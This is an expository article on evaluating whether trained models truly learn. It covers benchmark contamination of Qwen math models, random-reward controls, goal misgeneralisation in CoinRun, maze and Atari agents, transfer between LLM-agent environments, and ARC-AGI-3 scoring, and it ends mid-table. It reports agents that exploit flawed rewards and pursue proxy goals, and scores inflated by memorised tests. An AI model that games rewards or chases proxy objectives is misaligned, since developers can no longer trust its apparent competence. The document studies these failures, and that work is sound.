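Qwen's training data may also have contained the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and asked them to continue. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly.

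| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

From the same partial text, Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, and Llama 2.4%. Skill at mathematics can't explain how a model reproduces the rest of a question word for word. The drop to zero on newer problems makes it very likely that Qwen saw much of MATH-500 before this training began.

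This doesn't prove that memorisation caused the gain from random rewards, so Wu and colleagues repeated the training on problems that Qwen could not have seen. A program generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations, such as squares and fractions combined in five or ten steps. For each length, they used 700 problems for training and 300 for testing. Answers often had many decimal places and were rarely exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit. For an answer $a$ and a true value $b$, it was

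$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 instead of 100 earns about 0.75.

With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and eventually outperformed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most small gains, which faded when the problems were lengthened from five steps to ten. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, performance collapsed.

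The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve this model on every mathematical task. It is less conclusive about memorisation, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. A habit that helps with word problems may not help with ten-step calculations. Memorisation and clipping are also compatible explanations, since Wu and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens memorised answers because the model already gives them a high probability.

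In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the network. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards, which are unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. As training with incorrect rewards continued, Qwen became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo2 became worse at both.

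Yan and colleagues traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20. When they restored the original weights in part of these layers, accuracy on a set of MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%. The original model scored 78% there, so restoring the weights removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed the same.

This is good evidence that these layers contribute to the gain on MATH-500, but weaker evidence that they do this by recalling memorised answers. Yan and colleagues classed questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, but a model could also improve on a question for other reasons. They saw an even larger drop, from 88% to 72%, on leaked questions from another test, MinervaMath, yet Qwen reproduced only 0.37% of MinervaMath problems in Wu and colleagues' completion test. The model may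 have memorised those answers without the exact wording of the questions, or the layers may do something besides recall.

Most of the gain also remained when Yan and colleagues weakened the suspect neurons more selectively, only on questions that a detector flagged as likely to trigger recall. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, but the intervention made the model fail only 19. The detector flagged none of the questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

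### Stronger starting models

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already good at the training problems, whether or not they have memorised the test. They used random rewards to train a Llama model that had already learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although training broke down around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on difficult AIME problems instead of easier ones, its score fluctuated without improving much.

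These results show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen's mathematics models, but they don't rule out memorisation. Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. They also point to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and possibly contaminated model that did not make similar gains. But in Shao and colleagues' experiments, that model improved on MATH-500 under random rewards, though more slowly.

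Their mathematical argument considers a group of $G$ responses, of which $n_c$ are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct responses together would receive $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$ more reward than if each had received the group's average. Random rewards reduce this amount by an average of

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},$$

with a variance a quarter as large. For 16 responses, the average loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. This helps explain why training is less erratic for a model that is usually right.

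It doesn't explain why such a model improves. The average loss equals the original amount, so random rewards leave no useful signal on average, however strong the model is. The loss is also the same for a model with two correct responses out of 16 as for one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that strong models lose more through unrewarded correct answers than through rewarded wrong ones, but this too describes only how the signal is lost.

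*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, treats the cause of these gains as an open question, partly because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models. There is less dispute that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a reward works, since the model can reproduce much of that test and random rewards can also produce large gains on it. In a 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The problem affects much of the field, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

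### Three scores on new problems

To show that a language model learned something from a reward, developers should report the scores of the starting model, a copy trained with a random reward and a copy trained with the real reward. The test problems should be newer than the starting model, so that it can't have memorised them. If there are too few new problems, developers can generate some with a program, as Wu and colleagues did, but the generated problems should resemble the tasks that the claim is about.

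The untrained model's score needs to be measured as carefully as the others, because a poor prompt can make it too low. In the post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which formats the input as a conversation, greatly lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the model could already do without the template.

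Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model gets a few-shot prompt, which places a few solved examples before the question. Developers can use a separate set of problems to choose the best prompt for the untrained model.

Suppose that, on new problems, a model scores 40% with its best prompt before training, 45% after training with random rewards and 58% after training with real ones. Training with real rewards added 18 points, 13 more than training with random ones. Developers can attribute those 13 points to the real reward if the difference holds up over several runs of each kind. One run in Shao and colleagues' study took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors, so three control runs of that size would take about three days on the same hardware.

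Another useful control rewards any answer in the right format. If a model trained this way scores 55% in this example, most of the 13-point advantage may come from learning how to present an answer. Gupta and Joshi recommend running both controls, testing for memorised problems, and including at least one model from another family.

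## Testing which goal the agent has learned

A random-reward control can show that the real reward caused an agent's improvement, but not which goal the agent learned from it. To find that out, an evaluator needs to test the agent on levels where pursuing the intended objective leads to different behaviour from pursuing a proxy.

### Why more of the same levels don't help

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the levels that cannot separate two goals. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy's reward, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if

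$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta) ,$$

which means that every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese.

Adding a few distinguishing levels to training may not be enough to stop the agent from learning the proxy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the levels is distinguishing. A policy that follows the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. Training that only gets within $\alpha$ of the optimum can therefore still produce this policy.

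If the cheese is away from its usual location in 1% of held-out mazes, a mouse that ignores the cheese and goes to that location can still score 0.99. A random sample of 100 mazes has a 37% chance of including none of these. Evaluators should therefore deliberately build levels that show which goal the agent has learned, and report the results on them separately.

### A procedure for separating goals

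1. List plausible proxies by looking for what the training levels have in common. The reward may always lie in the same direction or place, the target may have two visual features that always occur together, or success may require an intermediate step that could become a goal in itself. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler to recognise than the intended goal or that occur more often.
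2. For each proxy, build levels where it parts from the intended goal. Keep everything else as it was in training, and check that the agent can still reach the intended goal.
3. Before running the test, write down what an agent with each goal would do.
4. Record the agent's behaviour as well as its return. Useful records include which object it reaches first, where it ends up, and whether it dies or gets stuck.
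5. On the same levels, run a policy that follows the proxy alone. Such a policy often collects some reward by accident, and the agent has to do better than that.

For CoinRun, the platform game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the predictions might look like this:

| Test level | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that moves right | Agent that seeks the end wall |
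|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the middle | Goes to the coin | Runs on to the end | Runs on to the wall |
| Coin in the middle, and an end wall that the agent can walk through | Goes to the coin | Walks through the wall | Stops at the wall |

The level in the first row can't distinguish the last two agents, which is why the second is needed.

### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with the coin in random places they could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

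The experimenters counted it as goal misgeneralisation if an agent missed the moved coin and reached the end, and as a failure of capability if it died or got stuck on ordinary levels. An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so they also calculated how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Even the agents that had always found the coin at the end in training missed the moved coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they may not have ignored it completely.

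Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Moving the coin in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and moving the coin more often reduced it further.

To find out whether the original agents were moving right or seeking the wall, researchers made the end wall permeable. The agents reached the wall in 114 episodes and went through it every time, which supports the explanation that they were moving right.

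The agents also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training. It gave its highest values to positions just before the end wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on its estimates. The critic had learned a different proxy from the one shown by the agents' behaviour, so an evaluator who inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted that the agents would stop at the wall.

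### Other proxies in simple worlds

Varying the target's position in training doesn't help much if the variation is small. In their maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged that region in successive experiments. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

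In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not learn to seek a fixed location instead. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to reach it. Either choice is consistent with the training reward, which did not distinguish between colour and shape. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, they needed to include training levels where the line was not the yellow object.

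A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. An agent that collects useless keys and then opens every chest still gets the full undiscounted return if it has enough time, so the evaluator may notice this proxy only by counting keys.

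Shah and colleagues used a random policy to detect a similar habit. Their agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes had little reason to learn that shields are useless when there are no monsters.

In 200-step tests, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields about as often as a random policy, which suggests they did so by accident. The agent trained on short episodes continued to collect more shields and fewer apples than they did. It still ate some apples, so its goal was somewhere between the intended one and collecting shields at all times.

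The method also works without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. These examples fit both the goal "ask for whatever is unknown" and the goal "ask at least one question before answering". Expressions without unknowns distinguish the two goals. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?", which fits only the second.

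### A score of 59% that a simple proxy nearly matches

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the moved-coin experiment with an agent trained in the same way. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that chose at random between moving right, up and to the right, and down and to the right collected it in 55.50% of levels, so the agent's result is only weak evidence that it had learned to find coins.

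The difference of 3.63 percentage points is not due to chance. If the baseline also ran on 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.591 \times 0.409 + 0.555 \times 0.445}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0031 ,$$

or 0.31 points, so the agent's lead is more than 11 standard errors. But statistical significance doesn't show that the agent was looking for the coin. The agent had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, while the baseline had not. Suppose a path to the right touches the coin in 65% of levels. A policy that survives long enough to get there 85% of the time collects 55% of the coins, and one that survives 91% of the time collects 59%. Better survival could therefore explain the whole difference.

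Armstrong and colleagues watched the agent to check this explanation. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in plain view behind it. A single recording doesn't show how common this was. An evaluator could count how often the agent reaches the end without the coin and how often it then turns back. A better baseline would also avoid hazards as well as the agent does. An evaluator could create one by training an agent to reach the end of levels without coins, then counting how many invisible coins it would have touched.

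They then tested an agent modified to use an algorithm called ACE. It recorded the first 50 steps in each of 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at an example of each and chose the one for reaching the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using that function as its reward.

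| Policy | Levels where it collects the coin | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, averaging both candidate rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The modified agent also went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had got stuck at the wall, which better survival alone can't explain. But some of the modified agent's higher score may come from its extra practice on test levels, which the standard agent didn't get. A control agent given the same practice with the other candidate reward could have tested this.

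ACE is a proprietary algorithm, and its developers ran this test themselves on a single game, so outsiders can't check how it finds its candidates or whether it would find the right ones elsewhere.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether a policy that earns little reward is still pursuing a goal. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. Under the first, an agent was trying to maximise some reward function $R$. Under the second, a device $d$ was following a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by prior probabilities $\eta$:

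$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d) .$$

A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

The experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The possible goals were the cells the agent could reach, and the possible devices were rules that depend only on the type of cell directly ahead. In the table, a lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

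| Policy | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows one memorised path and moves at random elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test separates the policy with the wrong goal from the incapable one. But it gives the policies with the right and wrong goals the same value, 0.9999, so it can't identify the goal without further information. To identify it, the evaluator can compare how well particular goals explain the trajectory.

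Suppose an agent takes the best move for its goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the four moves at random. Overall, it takes the best move with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. A step that is best for reaching the corner but not for reaching the cheese is therefore 37 times as likely if the corner is the goal, and three such steps are about 50,000 times as likely. On a level where both goals have the same best moves, every step is equally likely under either goal, so the evaluator can't tell which one the agent has learned.

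The grid experiment used scripted paths designed to imitate each kind of behaviour, so it shows that the formula works on clear cases but doesn't test it on trained networks. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. The division into agents and devices also doesn't fit systems of several agents. For most evaluations, a short list of named goals and written predictions is more practical.

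### Easier Atari games that agents fail

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced software that changes Atari games by editing the console's memory during play. It can recolour objects and freeze or remove enemies. Many of these changes make a game easier for people, but agents trained on the original often do much worse.

A year later, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested agents trained for 200 million frames and compared them with 128 people on 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. The table shows some of the results for agents trained with PPO.

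| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | People, original | People, changed | Random, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 18 | −15 | −15.2 | −12.2 | −20.6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 35.8 | 0.5 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 | 0 | 460 | 2,431 | 0 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 301 | 9 | 1,373 | 7,540 | 7.5 |
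| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 997 | 674 | 202 |

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the random policy's score on each version. If $M$ and $R$ are the player's and the random policy's scores on the original game, and $M'$ and $R'$ are their scores on the changed one, the change in performance is

$$\frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|} .$$

In Pong, this is −85% for PPO and +55% for people. In one version of Asterix, the random policy's score rose from 219 to 2,063. PPO's raw score fell by 35% in that version, but its lead over random play fell by 58%.

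People did better on the changed versions of 13 of the 15 games and worse on the other two. They always played the changed version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. IMPALA, one of the more robust algorithms in the study, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

### Wrong goal or brittle skill

Blüml and colleagues interpret these failures as evidence of misaligned policies that choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. This category is broader than goal misgeneralisation, which Shah and colleagues define as requiring that the agent still perform some non-trivial task almost optimally in the new setting. The agent must also be capable of the intended task there, meaning that a little extra training would produce good performance.

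The Pong agents don't seem to meet the first condition. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and earlier research found that agents use its position to predict where the ball will go. When the opponent's paddle stands still, the agents miss the ball and lose points without competently achieving anything else, which looks like a brittle skill. With the same reward, agents that saw the game through masks marking each object's position scored 12 on the changed version, while those that saw ordinary images scored −15.

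Colour changes support the same conclusion. When the experimenters made the player red in Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1. The rules and the reward were the same, so the most likely explanation is that the network no longer recognised the images. A change that makes a game easier for a person can still produce images unlike any in the agent's training.

Kangaroo is harder to classify. The player is supposed to reach her joey at the top of the screen, but the agents learned to punch monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points as the goal in the game's manual. Because the agents learned the better-rewarded behaviour, this is a flaw in the reward rather than goal misgeneralisation.

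PPO's score of 0 without monkeys is also hard to interpret. In the 2024 study, which used shorter training, agents trained from the start without monkeys or coconuts scored 0 as well, probably because they never got far enough to find a reward. Agents did learn to reach the joey when Delfosse and colleagues let them start on a random floor, which was sometimes closer to it.

In Pong, by contrast, agents trained on the changed version scored 18.1 on it, while agents trained on the original scored −12.6. This shows that the changed game can be learned, but not that the original agents were able to play it. To test that, an evaluator could briefly train an original agent on the changed game and compare its progress with a new agent's. Fast progress would show that the original agent already had most of the required skill. To claim that it had the wrong goal, the evaluator would still need evidence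 that it pursued some other goal well.

### Training on levels that expose the proxy

The share of training levels that must distinguish the goal from the proxy varies by task. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels helped a lot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on three maze tasks and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents learned the proxy in two of the tasks unless the share was about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Agents that learned the proxy still scored highly when graded by the proxy's reward, which shows that they had kept their skills.

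Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried methods that choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. If a mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of those mazes. In theory, this solves the problem, because a policy that can see the whole level could be optimal on every level, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including one of only distinguishing levels.

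The methods helped but did not always work. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, all of them produced the intended behaviour when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. The most advanced method, which also edits levels, worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested when the experimenters gave it the exact best return for each level. When it instead estimated that return from the agent's own best attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on the task with keys and chests. Agents rarely opened many chests by luck, so the method underestimated how much better they could do.

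All of this requires a reward that is correct on the distinguishing levels, and a new set of those levels for the final test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions, and mapped the return for each. The map shows where an agent still fails, which an average return would not show.

Earlier training can also leave an agent with a proxy goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, then retrained 96 of them to reach a second object. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

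The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}} .$$

The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, so evaluators can't assume that one feature will always dominate. Agents also still favoured features of their first target after retraining.

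Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the value of a target's features until their sum reaches a certain level. Suppose that level is 4, all values start at 0, and shape and colour are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. Because red already has a value of 2, training on a red ring then adds only 2 points, raising red to 3 and ring to 1. Cross keeps its value of 2, so the agent will prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, although its latest training rewarded only rings.

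When Brown and Young fitted the full model to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young ran each agent's training only once, and all the agents had the same network design and worked in similar mazes. Still, an evaluator who tests a retrained agent should add its earlier targets to the list of proxies.

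## Unseen tasks and do-nothing agents for language-model agents

Earlier training matters even more when an agent is built on a language model, because that training covered much of the internet. Developers can keep a set of tasks out of reinforcement learning, but the model may already have been trained on those tasks, their solutions or the facts behind them, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B probably was on much of MATH-500. The generalisation gap doesn't reveal this, because a model that has already seen both the training tasks and the held-out tasks may do equally well on both, leaving a gap of about zero.

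### Private, new and fictional tasks

Evaluators can keep the test tasks private, use tasks newer than the model, or generate a fictional world for the test.

| Remedy | What the model can't have read | How the remedy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | The tasks and their answers | Developers can train the model on close imitations, and testing it through a company's servers exposes the tasks |
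| Tasks newer than the model | Anything written after its training data ends | The next model may have read them, and a new task may need only an old trick |
| Fictional worlds | The facts | The agent can learn the generator's habits, and the worlds are simpler than the real one |

Private tests did not fully protect ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them, describes a check of Google's Gemini 3 in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Testers gave the model grids of integers without naming the benchmark or explaining which colour each integer stood for. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those integers stand for in ARC puzzles.

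This is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show that the model had seen a private puzzle. The foundation argues that the model wouldn't need to have seen one, because developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, this training prepares a model for both. The foundation therefore recommends that private tasks differ in kind from anything public.

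A task's date is easier to check than its secrecy, since anyone can compare the date with the model's training cutoff. But a task that is too new to be in one model's training data may be in the next model's, so evaluators need a steady supply of new tasks.

In a fictional world, a model can't rely on facts it remembers. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) generate such worlds with fixed rules and no language model. A program invents people, links them by family and friendship, and writes an article about each one from a template. It also generates questions with up to seven links, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?", and works out the exact answers. The agent receives only the question and has to search the articles.

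Kabra and colleagues used SynthWorlds, a benchmark with two versions of the same questions, to measure how much their agents relied on memory. One version uses real names, and the other keeps the relationships but replaces the names with invented ones. An agent that relies only on searching should do equally well on both. The table shows how many more F1 points four models scored with real names. F1 measures the overlap between the given answer and the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

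| Model | Lead with real names before training | After training in a fictional world |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.0 | 8.4 |

Training on real Wikipedia questions instead widened Qwen2.5-3B's lead to 11 points. But fictional training closed the gap only for the two Qwen models. The changes for Llama and Phi are small compared with the standard errors, so fictional training doesn't reliably stop a model from using its memory.

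Agents can also find shortcuts in a fictional world. When Kabra and colleagues added conditions to the questions, such as a person's hobby, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search tool, because a rare attribute was enough to find the right article. The agents stopped breaking questions into steps, which made them worse at real questions.

### From one environment to another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger change by training agents in one environment and testing them in four others. They used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion (3B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows the 7B model's scores, averaged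 over eight attempts per task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

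Training raised an agent's score by an average of 41 points in its own environment but by only 3.44 in the other environments, where 15 of the 20 scores rose. This smaller gain depended heavily on the test environment. The 20 changes add up to 69 points, and 42 of those come from tests in BabyAI, where every agent improved. The average change was about zero in SearchQA and −1.4 in ALFWorld.

The 7B model trained on BabyAI had the worst result, with its WebShop score falling from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop doesn't. Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on the list and could no longer choose valid actions without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model trained with the same lists and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36.

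An unlucky training run could also explain the drop, since averaging eight attempts doesn't reduce variation between training runs. But the drop appeared again when a 7B agent trained first in TextCraft and then in BabyAI. It scored 23.0 on WebShop, compared with 38.30 after TextCraft alone. An evaluator could test the proposed explanation by adding a list of available actions to WebShop and checking whether the agent's score recovers.

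A test within one environment would not have revealed any of this. After the 7B model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The tests in other environments are also limited. Those environments were not part of the agents' reinforcement learning, but all five environments are older than the Qwen2.5 models, so the models' earlier training data may have included text about them.

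Kabra and colleagues got a more favourable result with the same two Qwen models and the same training algorithm. Agents trained in one fictional world did as well in a newly generated world of the same size, at every level of difficulty. In a world ten times larger, where searches returned more irrelevant articles, they did slightly worse. They could not have memorised the answers, because both worlds were new.

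The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of unseen task. The new fictional worlds had the same templates, kinds of relationship and search tool as the training world, so they were like new game levels from the same generator. The tasks Xi and colleagues gave their agents were in effect different games.

Training on fictional material also helped with real articles. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and from 16.2 to 35.4 on FRAMES, a harder set. The facts and writing style differed from those in training, but the agent used a search tool in the same way. In Xi and colleagues' study, the 7B model's largest gain in a new environment also came when it was trained on one task that involves searching, SearchQA, and tested on another, WebShop. These results suggest that agents transfer their skills to new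 facts more easily than to new controls, although neither study varied the two separately.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on small games without telling them the rules or the goal, so they have to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 possible colours and has at most seven kinds of action. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another.

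The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet and reserves another 55 private games for a competition in which programs run offline. The hidden games are deliberately harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

A high score on the public games is weak evidence of general skill. The foundation itself released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves, much as the Brute replayed action sequences on deterministic Atari games.

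The score measures how efficiently an agent learns each game. Ten people try every game, and the reference for a level is the middle action count among those who finished it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. If the reference is $h$ actions and the agent needs $a$, its score for level $\ell$ is

$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

If the reference is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores $(10/100)^2 = 0.01$, or 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the agent can reason for any length of time between them. On the official leaderboard, the foundation stops an agent after five times the human number of actions, so an agent that needs 100 actions here would reach the limit at 50 and score 0.

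Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell\,S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of levels completed and unfinished levels score 0. An agent that completes the first three of five levels as efficiently as the human reference gets $(1+2+3)/15 = 40\%$. An agent that completes all five but takes 58% more actions than the reference on each also gets 40%. Evaluators should therefore report the number of levels completed next to the score.

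When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% on those games and 13.33% on the public ones. The semi-private games are harder by design, so the difference between these two scores doesn't measure overfitting. To separate overfitting from difficulty, an evaluator would need public and semi-private games that are equally hard.

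Scores on the same hidden games also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. In July, OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that these two features greatly improved GPT-5.6's results.

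The next table combines that comparison with later scores from ARC Prize's results page and from Faisal (2026), who covered the foundation's December results in *ARC Prize 2026*. The highest scores for the OpenAI and Google models come from a provider adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
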